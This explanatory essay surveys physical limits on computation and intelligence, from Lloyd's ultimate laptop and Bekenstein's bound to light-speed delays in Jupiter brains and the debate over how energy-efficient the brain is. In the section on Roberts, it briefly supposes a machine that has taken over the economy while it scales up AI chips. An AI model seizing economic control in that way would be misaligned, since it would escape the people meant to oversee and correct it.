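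The Margolus–Levitin bound depends on the energy a computer contains, whether or not it uses that energy up. A reversible machine could keep computing with the same energy. Lloyd points out that splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the maximum total number of operations per second, because each processor then runs more slowly.

*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that quantum computers already reach the bound if E counts only the energy of the interactions that carry out their logic. Ordinary computers fall far short because each of their gates moves millions of electrons.

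Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. He combined Einstein's E = mc² with the uncertainty principle to get c²/h, or about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Lloyd reports criticism of this derivation, including the objection that Bremermann misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Applying the Margolus–Levitin bound to the same mass gives exactly four times as much, so Bremermann's figure is close to the later bound even if his derivation is flawed.

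Cryptographers use Bremermann's limit to decide how long a secret key must be. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at the limit and testing one key per operation, would try every 256-bit key in a few minutes. Trying every 512-bit key would take it about 10⁷² years.

### The information in a region

Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory in 1981. A system that fits inside a sphere of radius R and has total energy E, including the energy of its mass, can hold at most

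I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram inside a one-litre sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Adding energy raises the limit, but only up to a point, because too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. Lloyd writes in *Computational capacity of the universe* that black holes hold exactly as much information as Bekenstein's formula allows. A black hole the size of a one-litre sphere would hold about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits and weigh about seven times as much as the Earth. Ordinary objects hold far less than the formula permits.

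### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In 2000 Lloyd calculated the physical limits on a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the ultimate laptop. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy, with which the Margolus–Levitin bound allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

To estimate the maximum memory, Lloyd counted the states that this much energy could take inside a litre. The number is largest if all the matter is turned into radiation, which would have a temperature of 590 million kelvins and could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. A laptop with one terabyte of storage holds about 8 × 10¹² bits, roughly 18 orders of magnitude fewer. Lloyd's estimate is well below Bekenstein's limit because Bekenstein's formula covers every possible system of that size and energy.

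Nobody could build this machine. Its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and no known material or technique could contain the radiation or control the memory's exact state throughout the computation.

The laptop would also be impossible to cool. It has to remove its errors as it works, but its surface can radiate away only a limited number of bits each second. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would have to take in and give off energy at a rate of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. At that rate, energy equivalent to its own mass would pass through it in less than a nanosecond.

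Lloyd also estimated the computing power of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If most of them stored one bit each and the natural interactions between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, the computer could carry out about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. That is about eleven orders of magnitude slower than the ultimate laptop, but it requires no explosion. Getting data in and out would still be a serious problem, because reading a memory of 10²³ bits at 10¹² bits a second takes thousands of years.

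Squeezing the kilogram into a black hole would leave the maximum speed unchanged but cut the memory to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. The hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after performing at most about 10³² operations. Physicists do not yet have the theory of quantum gravity needed to determine whether anyone could recover an answer from its radiation.

### Fast computation at low energy

Lloyd's speed limit assumes that every logical operation takes the computer to an orthogonal state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that operations don't have to do this.

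Imagine that a computer keeps track of its current step with a marker that moves along a track, one position per step. In an ordinary computer, the marker is in one position at a time. Jordan instead uses a quantum marker, spread out as a wave about as long as the whole computation of G steps. When the wave moves by one position, the computer carries out another step, but the wave still overlaps almost completely with where it was before. The computer's state has therefore hardly moved toward an orthogonal state, and the Margolus–Levitin bound limits only how quickly it can reach one. By the time the wave has passed all G steps, the computer has gone through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is.

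The wave has to start before the first real step and finish after the last, so Jordan adds idle steps at both ends. In his worked example the track has 5G stations, and reading the result gives the finished answer with a probability of at least 88 per cent. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the steps still happen in the right order because their timings are linked.

In this design, the number of steps per second per joule grows in proportion to G, without limit. The machine doesn't get faster as G grows. In the basic version it slows down, but its energy falls faster than its speed. Jordan's design is a mathematical construction, and a physical version would need a very long, precisely controlled track.

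The Margolus–Levitin theorem is still correct. No system can pass through orthogonal states faster than its energy allows, so the bound applies in full to an ordinary digital computer, which enters a clearly different state at every step. But the theorem does not limit how many logical operations a quantum computer can perform between one orthogonal state and the next, so Lloyd's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ is not a strict maximum for every possible machine.

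Jordan argues that a general speed limit requires further assumptions, such as a maximum density of information and a maximum speed for signals. In his design, the wave travels from one station to the next, so the number of steps per second is limited if the stations cannot be arbitrarily close together and nothing moves faster than light. Physicists have good reasons to accept both assumptions, so there is probably still a limit, but it may be higher than Lloyd's figure.

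### How long could AI computation keep growing?

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts asks what would happen if people, or a machine that had taken over the economy, kept adding AI chips to a single computer. The computer's mass grows in proportion to the number of chips, while its radius grows only as the cube root of that number. The radius at which an object becomes a black hole is proportional to its mass, so a large enough computer must collapse into a black hole.

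Roberts considers a pile of Nvidia servers, each of which holds eight chips, weighs 130 kilograms and takes up 0.15 cubic metres. He finds that the pile would become a black hole at about 10³⁷ chips. At the servers' density, it would be a ball nearly three times as wide as the Earth's orbit, with the mass of roughly 150 million Suns. GPT-4's training, by comparison, used on the order of 10⁴ chips.

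The calculation assumes that the servers keep their normal density, but gravity would crush them long before they reached the calculated limit. Cold matter collapses once it exceeds two or three times the mass of the Sun, which these servers would reach with fewer than 10³⁰ chips. Builders could avoid both limits by spreading the machines out in space, though signals would take longer to travel between them. Roberts's number therefore applies only to a single compact machine.

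Money would run out much sooner. Roberts put the cost of a leading cluster at about $100 million and assumed that each new generation would cost ten times as much, so he expected about five more generations before a single cluster would cost more than the world produces in a year. Going from 10⁴ to 10³⁷ chips takes 33 tenfold increases, but at one every two years, that would take only 66 years.

Roberts concludes that the physical limits matter to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably not to those who see it as a technology, even a transformative one. He notes that people can already reason and do science without AI chips, so it is not clear that these limits would keep AI from doing the same. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* predicts that improvements in software, chip technology and chip production will eventually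 level off, and adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before that.

### The distance from present machines

To compare these limits with present machines, we need a rough conversion from FLOP to logical operations. One FLOP on the 16-bit numbers common in AI takes roughly a thousand logical operations. Each chip in Roberts's server performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the server performs about 8 × 10¹⁸ logical operations per second. It draws about 10 kilowatts, so each operation uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

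| Measure | Present server | Physical limit or estimate | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation, if each erases one bit at 300 K | 10⁻¹⁵ joules | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer's limit) | 5 to 6 |
| Operations per second per kilogram, ordinary matter | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁴⁰ (Lloyd's estimate) | 23 |
| Operations per second per kilogram, all mass turned into energy | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ (Lloyd's ultimate laptop) | 34 |

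If the conversion is wrong by a factor of ten, each gap changes by one order of magnitude. Physics does limit computation, but present machines are at least five orders of magnitude from the limit in energy use, even if they keep erasing bits, and more than twenty orders of magnitude from it in speed per unit of mass.

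## How does the speed of light limit a thinking machine?

Physics allows far more computation than any present machine performs, but the parts of a machine also have to exchange results. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). A larger machine has room for more parts, but signals take longer to cross it. The delay between sending a signal and receiving it is called latency, and the faster the parts run, the more work they could have done while waiting for a signal.

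Computers already run into this limit. According to *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019), a signal can no longer cross a chip within one tick of the chip's clock, and in a stadium-sized supercomputer it can take several hundred ticks to arrive. Such supercomputers are still useful because programmers divide the work so that processors seldom wait for distant ones.

### Trading size for speed

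The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second and take 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light covers about 375 kilometres in that time. A machine that signals at the speed of light could therefore be 375 kilometres across and have the same internal delay as a brain.

If the machine's parts ran a thousand times faster than the brain's, they could do a thousand times more work while waiting for a signal to cross the machine. To keep the brain's ratio of waiting to working, the machine would have to shrink to 375 metres across. At a million times the brain's speed, it would have to shrink to about 37 centimetres, which is still wider than a brain. It would have to be as small as a brain only if its parts ran 2.5 million times faster, which is the ratio of the speed of light to the speed of a nerve signal.

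Bostrom makes a similar comparison in *Superintelligence* by calculating how large a system can be if a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. With nerve signals, the limit is 0.11 cubic metres, a ball about 60 centimetres wide. With electronic or optical signals at 70 per cent of the speed of light, it is 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, a ball about 1,050 kilometres wide, the size of a dwarf planet. A human brain takes up about 0.0013 cubic metres, so by this standard signal delay isn't what limits its size.

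Making the machine a million times faster uses up nearly all of those eighteen orders of magnitude, because its width has to shrink by a factor of a million and its volume by the cube of that, to about 0.6 cubic metres.

The answer also depends on which delay one uses as the standard. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg notes that the human mind as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act. He concludes from this that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could extend over about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down.

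| Speed compared with a brain | Width, if a signal may take 1.25 ms to cross | Width, by Bostrom's standard | Width, by Sandberg's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 375 km | 1,050 km | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 times | 375 m | 1 km | 30 km |
| 1,000,000 times | 37 cm | 1 m | 30 m |

Distances on Earth become a serious obstacle to communication between very fast minds. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the globe, and a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience that as more than 18 hours. Bostrom suggests that fast minds might move into computers in the same building if they need to work closely together.

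### Sandberg's Jupiter brains

A "Jupiter brain" is a hypothetical computer the size of a planet or larger. To compare such machines with brains and chips, Sandberg calculates S, the number of steps one part of a system could complete in the time a signal takes to cross the whole system. For the human brain, he assumes a length of 10 centimetres, signals travelling at 100 metres a second and a neural cycle of one millisecond, which makes S about 1.

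Sandberg's first design, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. It couldn't be much larger, because at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres the pressure inside would break the chemical bonds in diamond. Its switches take a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) to operate, and he groups them into nodes 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in that time. Each node has about a hundred links, of which only one in a hundred goes to a distant node.

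Even these few long links need about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. All the nodes fit into a surface layer 1,350 metres thick, and cables fill the rest of the planet. The number of nodes can grow as the cube of the radius, but the volume of cable grows as the fourth power, so wiring takes up a larger share of the volume in a larger brain of this kind.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries each second, is a separate problem. Sandberg considers a modest million bits a second for each link, but Zeus, at 4 K, is so cold that it can radiate only ten gigawatts of heat. His calculation mistakenly assumes 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, when the layer he describes has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸. Even with the smaller number, ten gigawatts would allow only about 70 bits a second on each link if all the signalling energy turned into heat. To reach a million bits a second, the links would have to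 recover more than 99.99 per cent of that energy.

Uranos, the second design, is a swarm of machines orbiting a Sun-like star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It can use a large share of the star's power, and on Sandberg's figures it could erase about 3 × 10¹³ times as many bits a second as Zeus. The third, Chronos, is a ball of quark matter, denser than an atomic nucleus, with a radius of 100 kilometres. It is the least credible of the three, because a body of its mass would normally be a black hole with a radius of more than 700,000 kilometres. It is hard to see how the rapid rotation Sandberg relies on could prevent this.

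| Design | Radius | Typical delay | S | Time a brain takes for S cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 9,000 km | 0.04 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 15 months |
| Uranos | 150 million km | 11 minutes | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 21,000 years |
| Chronos | 100 km | 0.3 milliseconds | 3 × 10²⁰ | 10 billion years |

Chronos has the shortest delay but by far the highest S, because its parts run at the speed of nuclear reactions. The waits in the last column are probably too long, since a switch does much less in one step than a neuron does in one cycle. If a thousand steps do the work of one neural cycle, the wait in Zeus is still equivalent to 11 hours.

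Sandberg concludes that practically every combination of tiny or gigantic and fast or slow minds seems possible in principle. He leaves aside limits on software, which he says might turn out to be more fundamental than those of physics.

His later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015) compares the two options more directly. A solid ball of fast circuits that loses heat only by radiating it melts if its radius exceeds about 470 metres. If the circuits are reversible and run at 3 per cent of full speed, each cubic metre gives off a thousandth of the heat, because the circuits take fewer steps and waste less energy on each one. The ball can then have a radius of 470 kilometres, and although each part is slower, it does about 30 million times as much computation in total.

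The slower machine is also less unified. Its parts have more time to exchange signals during each step, so the region that can stay synchronised is about 30 times wider. But the whole machine is a thousand times wider, so it contains about 30,000 times as many of these regions. Sandberg concludes that a larger computer is always better if only total capacity matters, but that the speed of light limits its size if the parts have to stay synchronised.

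### One mind or many

How much delay a machine can tolerate depends on the work. If a signal takes ten minutes to travel between two halves of a machine, they can still search a long list for a useful drug. Each can take half the list, work for a year and then report its best candidates, so the delay hardly matters. But in a calculation of a million steps, each of which needs the previous result from the other half, they will spend 19 years just waiting for messages.

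A deadline also limits which parts of a machine can contribute to a decision, because a request must reach each part and its answer must return in time. In one millisecond light can travel 150 kilometres and back, so no hardware further away than that can help with a decision due within a millisecond. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) states more generally that there is an upper limit on the computing power an agent can use within a given response time, and that this limit also applies to groups of agents that communicate.

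An animal's brain has to respond within strict time limits because it controls a body. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that larger brains have longer internal paths, while the speed at which bodies move stays much the same. A machine that designs drugs or proves theorems has no body to control, so it can be larger and respond more slowly.

Sandberg points out that the brain copes with its own delays by having fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, while slower systems step in when needed. People still experience themselves as a single mind. He conjectures that a mind with more of these levels could be much larger without losing its unity, although its highest levels would be very slow.

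*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of about 25 researchers who considered machine intelligences made of satellite swarms around a giant black hole. Messages within a swarm around a Sun-like star would take about ten minutes, but around a giant black hole they could take days or years. The participants suggested that this delay might matter more than the available power in determining whether such a swarm is one mind or a loose federation. They expected its parts to do as much as possible locally and synchronise rarely, with fast local processes under slower regional and global ones.

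More equipment can increase how much data gets through, but it can't remove the delay. Curtis and colleagues consider a swarm with a radius of about 3.3 light years. Once there is about a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes) to send, storage devices that orbit to their destination can deliver it at an average rate comparable to a radio link of a few gigabits a second, but one orbit takes about 30,000 years.

The workshop report also raises the possibility that a coherent mind has no maximum size, provided that its design can adapt to ever longer delays. If messages take years, each region has to make nearly all its decisions without hearing from the others. Officials of the East India Company in eighteenth-century Calcutta faced a similar problem. A letter to London took about six months, and the Company's directors often learned of a war after it had started. Whether to call such a machine one mind is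 partly a matter of definition, but one practical test is whether information in one part can affect a decision in another before the decision is due. By that test, a very large machine could be a single mind for questions that can wait a century, though it would be many minds for everything else.

A federation of this kind could still be a collective superintelligence. But Bostrom expects that no loosely connected group will be able to solve certain problems whose parts depend on one another and can't be checked separately. Those problems would depend on the capability of a single, tightly connected unit. A ball 375 metres wide could run a thousand times faster than a brain, spend the same share of its time waiting for signals, and have about 20 billion times the brain's volume. The light-speed limit therefore allows even a single mind to be far larger than a brain.

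### The reply from Goertzel and Loosemore

Sandberg included light-speed delays in a list of factors that might slow an intelligence explosion. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore replied that these delays are unlikely to matter for increases up to 100 or 1,000 times human level. They made no claim about millionfold or trillionfold increases, which they thought nobody could yet analyse sensibly.

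Goertzel and Loosemore start from how the brain sends signals. Silicon and copper weren't available to evolution, so the brain uses waves of electrical charge that travel along fluid-filled tubes and depend on slow molecular gates. They estimate that the same design with electronic signals could run a thousand times faster, and call this estimate conservative. Light-speed delays could prevent this speedup only if the brain happened to be close to two unrelated limits at once, one set by its chemistry and the other by the speed of light. They consider this coincidence implausible.

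The speeds of light and nerve signals are known, so this limit can be calculated rather than argued from plausibility. A brain-sized machine could run 2.5 million times faster than a brain before light-speed delays became worse, relative to its thinking speed, than the brain's own signal delays. The argument for superintelligence requires a speedup of only a thousand times.

Loosemore and Goertzel are less confident about bandwidth inside a single mind. If a component such as working memory has to connect every element to every other, ten times as many elements need about a hundred times as many connections. They accept that this could limit how deeply a machine thinks, and rely instead on making it think faster. Faster thinking would be enough for a speed superintelligence, but not necessarily for a quality superintelligence.

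In *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V*, Shainline, Chiles and colleagues (2018) calculate how large and fast a brain-like machine could be. Its artificial neurons would compute with superconducting circuits and communicate by light, in signals as faint as a single photon. The number that can act together depends on how far light travels during one cycle and on how small each neuron can be, and a device that handles light is hard to make smaller than its wavelength. They calculate that a system the size of a large data centre could hold 100 trillion neurons, more than a thousand times as many as a human brain, and that these could oscillate in step a million times a second, compared with about 600 for the fastest brain rhythms they cite. The calculation is a projection for hardware that needs liquid-helium cooling, and their design for a one-centimetre chip has only 8,100 neurons. But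 it shows that the speed of light does not prevent a machine from being both larger and faster than the brain.

In their reply, Goertzel and Loosemore assume that the machine is fairly compact. If a single mind needed a campus of data centres two kilometres across, it could run about 190 times faster than a brain before its delays, relative to its speed, became longer than the brain's. If it needed hardware across a continent 4,000 kilometres wide, it would have to run at about a tenth of the brain's speed or organise its work so that distant parts seldom had to wait for one another.

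## How close is the human brain to the physical limits?

The speed of light allows minds far larger and faster than ours, but energy could be a tighter limit. If the brain already computes nearly as much per joule as physics permits, a machine could surpass it only by using more energy.

### Brain and chip compared

Most of the figures below come from *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay by Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience. He compares the brain with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. His GPU figures date from 2021.

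| Measure | Human brain | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest rate | about 1,000 spikes a second | about a billion clock ticks a second |
| Signal speed | up to 100 metres a second | about half the speed of light |
| Power | about 20 watts | about 300 watts |
| Memory | about 10¹⁵ bits | less than a thousandth of that |
| Size | 1.4 kilograms | a few square centimetres of silicon, plus cooling |
| Working life | a human lifetime | about five years |

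It is fair to compare signal speeds in brains and computers, because signals do the same job in both. It is harder to compare how often neurons fire with how often transistors switch. When a neuron fires, it sends a signal to thousands of other cells through junctions called synapses, and each synapse does something like a multiplication, whereas a transistor only switches on or off.

The brain uses 20 watts, about a fifth of the roughly 100 watts the body uses at rest. Size and power use show how efficient each design is, but they don't limit what engineers can build, since a machine doesn't have to fit into a skull or run on food. Working life is the most misleading comparison, because although a chip wears out much sooner than a brain, its owner can copy everything the AI running on it has learned onto a new one.

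### Why a larger brain would run into trouble

*The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), by the science writer Douglas Fox in Scientific American, describes the limits on brains. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which lie further apart and need longer axons, the fibres that carry signals. Thicker axons are faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent. By that rule, signals ten times as fast would need an axon about a hundred times as wide, using about a hundred times as much energy. Thicker axons also take up more space. If the bundle of axons between the two halves of the brain thickened enough to prevent longer delays as a brain grew, it would push the halves apart and cancel the benefit. Larger brains also have more heat to get rid of.

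Smaller neurons and thinner axons would save space, but they would be noisier. A neuron signals by opening ion channels, protein valves that heat can also open by accident. A thick axon has so many channels that one opening by accident hardly matters. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single channel can then set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

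Evolution has already avoided one of these limits in primates, where most neurons stay small as the brain grows. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later version of Fox's article, reports that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms. A rodent with as many neurons would need a brain of 45 kilograms. Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light and expects diminishing returns instead.

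Even if evolution has found the best way to arrange neurons, neurons may not be the best material. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. Fox takes this as a sign that evolution may have little left to improve. But he also notes that engineers can start again with new technologies, while evolution has to work with the parts it has. For example, a metal wire has no ion channels and carries signals about a million times faster than an axon.

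### Food and brain size

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers (2025) argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that human intelligence has already reached a physical limit. He says that a pregnant woman's gut could not supply enough energy for her own brain and her baby's if human brains were any larger.

There is good evidence that food limits brain size. As Scientific American reports, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the other great apes, which have 20 to 40 billion neurons, use about 9 per cent of their calories on their brains and spend up to eight hours a day finding food. Human brains use 20 per cent of our calories. She believes we can get enough energy for this only because our ancestors learned to cook, which gets more calories out of the same food.

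Dettmers cites no study for his claim about pregnancy. Even if the claim is right, it limits only the brain's size at birth, when it is about a third of its adult size, and the child could grow a larger brain later. The food limit is not fixed either, since cooking, which Dettmers also mentions, raised it by letting people get more energy from their food.

Machines get their energy from the grid, and a one-gigawatt power station produces as much power as 50 million human brains use. Neither the energy supply of a pregnant woman nor the width of an axon limits how capable a machine can be. Dettmers believes that digital computers are close to physical limits of their own, because moving data takes more time and energy the further it travels, and because each further improvement takes exponentially more resources. His argument is about chips and doesn't depend on how large a brain can grow.

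### Cannell's energy estimate

Cannell's claim is stronger because it covers ordinary computers as well as brains. He estimates that the brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy possible for a conventional computer of its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had estimated the gap at about a factor of a million.

Cannell starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. (One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.) He argues that a switch using this little energy would be wrong about half the time. With 0.1 electronvolts it would be wrong one time in a hundred, and a highly reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt, or about 50 times Landauer's limit.

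He then treats a wire as a row of segments, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that a bit loses one such unit of energy in every segment it crosses. Moving a bit one millimetre then takes about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules), or about 10 with a tenth of the voltage and error correction. Wires in real chips use energy in this range, which Cannell counts as support for his model.

By this method, the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt. The synapses need about the same, because Cannell assumes that precise synapses multiply with 8-bit accuracy, which takes about 100,000 charged particles per multiplication. He estimates that the brain actually uses 10 watts, so by his figures it has little room to become more energy-efficient.

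### The replies on wires

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil disputes each part of this estimate. Storing a bit reliably does take more energy than Landauer's limit, but a computer can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to be done with many charged particles. DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's figure for one 8-bit multiplication at about 6,000 electronvolts, and the minimum for a digital multiplication at less than 0.32 electronvolts. That minimum includes only the energy to erase the two inputs, so to reach it a circuit would have to undo all its intermediate steps without losing energy. Cannell objects that the minimum doesn't account for how real multipliers work.

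Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

The physicist Steven Byrnes explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* why chips nevertheless use about as much energy as Cannell's model predicts. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but about 0.7 millivolts is enough to send a readable signal along a wire. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both. Since the energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, the wires lose about half a million times as much energy as they need to. A tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor would solve this in principle. Byrnes knows of several such approaches, some demonstrated in the lab, but doesn't expect them in commercial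 chips soon.

Cannell's essay led to a public contest for the best technical arguments about it. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* includes a calculation for a commercially available coaxial cable, 100 metres long. At its theoretical capacity, the cable would lose about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The cable is about as thick as a thumb, too thick to use in a chip, but a hard limit on wires would apply to thick ones too. The contest's organiser, who described himself as a layman in this field, had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view. He came to think that the model of wires was "likely invalid", but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

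Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. His limit therefore depends on how the computer is built. It may still be a fair guide to what engineers can do with familiar methods, and Byrnes's doubts about commercial chips support that view.

Physicists have different expectations about how energy-efficient the brain is. David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's energy use because the brain uses so much energy. Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), thinks it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit. They can both be right if evolution has optimised the brain within the limits of what cells can do, and cells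 are poorly suited to reaching Landauer's limit.

A rough calculation supports Riedel. Cannell's figures imply that the brain sends about 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second. At 20 watts, each signal uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, which is about 70 million times Landauer's limit. If each signal is equivalent to one FLOP, or about a thousand logical operations, the brain uses about 70,000 times the limit per logical operation. By the same conversion, a present AI server uses between 100,000 and a million times the limit. The brain is therefore probably more efficient than today's machines, using perhaps a sixth as much energy per operation as the server, or a sixtieth if each signal is worth ten FLOP.

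### Ten thousand times faster

The brain's energy efficiency matters less if a machine can use more power. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. It first considers a crude model in which each neuron is either firing or not, and fixed circuits determine which neurons fire next. Such a machine would run at the full speed of its transistors, but the book accepts that it probably couldn't do a brain's work. Real spikes vary in strength and timing, and fixed circuits can't learn.

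That is why their estimate allows hundreds of transistors for each neuron and a thousand sequential operations for each spike. It also assumes the fastest neurons fire only a hundred times a second. With Cannell's figure of 1,000, the advantage would be a thousandfold.

The estimate leaves out energy and memory. A GPU keeps most of a network's connection strengths in memory chips a few centimetres away. Cannell calculates that fetching 10¹⁵ bits over three centimetres takes about 3,000 joules. A brain-sized network that did this a hundred times a second would use 300 kilowatts on fetching alone, and at 10,000 times that speed it would use three gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. According to the site, hardware from 2025 would be enough for minds overwhelmingly faster than ours, but this looks doubtful for a brain-sized network on ordinary GPUs.

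The brain avoids most of this energy use because its synapses both store information and compute. Engineers call hardware that copies this arrangement neuromorphic. Cannell estimates that a neuromorphic computer equivalent to the brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. Nobody has built one on this scale. If he is right, a mind a thousand times faster than ours would need about as much power as one of today's eight-chip AI servers.

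Cannell sees heat as an obstacle to the highest speeds. He calculates that a brain running a million times faster would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. His formula, however, applies to objects that lose heat only by radiating it. By the same formula, a 300-watt chip with an area of six square centimetres would reach about 1,700 K, hot enough to melt silicon. Real chips stay below about 370 K because fans or liquids carry the heat away. Cannell has explained that he meant the temperatures as a starting point, before any such cooling.

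Cooling is still a problem at a million times the brain's speed. To keep the brain's ratio of signal travel time to processing time, such a machine could be at most about 37 centimetres wide. Removing its 10 megawatts of heat would take about 48 litres of water a second, even if the water warmed by 50 degrees. At a thousand times the brain's speed, the machine would produce only 10 kilowatts of heat and could be 375 metres wide, so cooling it would be easy.

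### Total computation

Nobody knows how many FLOP per second it takes to match a brain. Joseph Carlsmith used four methods to estimate the number and warned that the evidence was inconclusive (*New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*). Cannell's figures imply between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. A one-gigawatt data centre could run about 100,000 eight-chip servers, which would together perform about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By Cannell's figures, that would match the arithmetic of at least 800,000 brains. If matching a brain took a hundred times Cannell's higher figure, the data centre would still match 8,000.

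Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic. Cannell calculates that a single GPU from 2021 could do as much arithmetic as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory, so holding one brain-sized network would take about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies at once, each at roughly human speed. The copies would share the same connections, so they would be more like one person working on a thousand tasks than a thousand different people.

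Energy would eventually limit the number of such machines. According to one estimate in the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, all the power the world now produces could run about 250 million human-level machines at 20 kilowatts each. Cannell expects machines to need much less, and thinks the world could run billions of them at a kilowatt each, and perhaps a trillion once they are as energy-efficient as brains. The brain's limits therefore hardly constrain the total computation machines could do. Cannell offers his analysis as a reason to expect slower progress after machines reach human level, but it gives no reason to think that they will stop there. If his forecast is right, they could form a collective superintelligence even if each one were no cleverer than a person.

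### The quality of the algorithm

None of these figures measures how well a mind uses its computation. Walsh's fast-thinking dog, for example, would be unlikely to learn chess through faster neurons alone. But speed is relevant to intelligence. Roth and his colleague Ursula Dicke found that the best predictors of intelligence across species are the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed at which they work. The dog would still have far fewer cortical neurons than a person. In a study of 29 healthy people, Edward Bullmore and his colleagues found the best working memory in those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas. Both studies found only correlations.

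Cannell argues that the brain's algorithms are also close to optimal. People can recognise a complex image in 0.1 to 1 second, and each stage of processing takes about ten milliseconds, so the brain needs at most about a hundred stages. Artificial networks trained on natural images also develop early layers that resemble those of the visual cortex. He concludes that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware, but an artificial brain could be far faster than a biological one.

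This is good evidence about vision, which evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve. It is much weaker evidence about mathematics or engineering. Cannell accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at tasks such as multiplying large numbers, and he leaves out the methods people use to discover theories of physics or design new algorithms. A superintelligence would have to surpass us at that kind of discovery and design, among other things.

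A chip can also use methods that are impractical for a brain. If a calculation has a million steps and each depends on the result of the one before, a chip that does a billion steps a second finishes in about a millisecond. A brain that takes ten milliseconds a step would need almost three hours, and it would have to avoid mistakes throughout.

The brain is better at learning from limited data. Cannell estimates that an older person has taken in about 10 billion words, while OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on roughly 100 billion and was still well short of human ability. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched human champions after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as he thinks a professional plays in ten years. AlphaZero needed only about 30 hours, but it considered many more imagined positions for each move, so the brain seems to learn more from each position.

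Human brains all run on roughly the same power, yet a few people can find proofs that most others struggle to follow. The quality of thought can therefore vary a great deal without a change in power, and no known physical limit prevents it from exceeding that of the best human minds.

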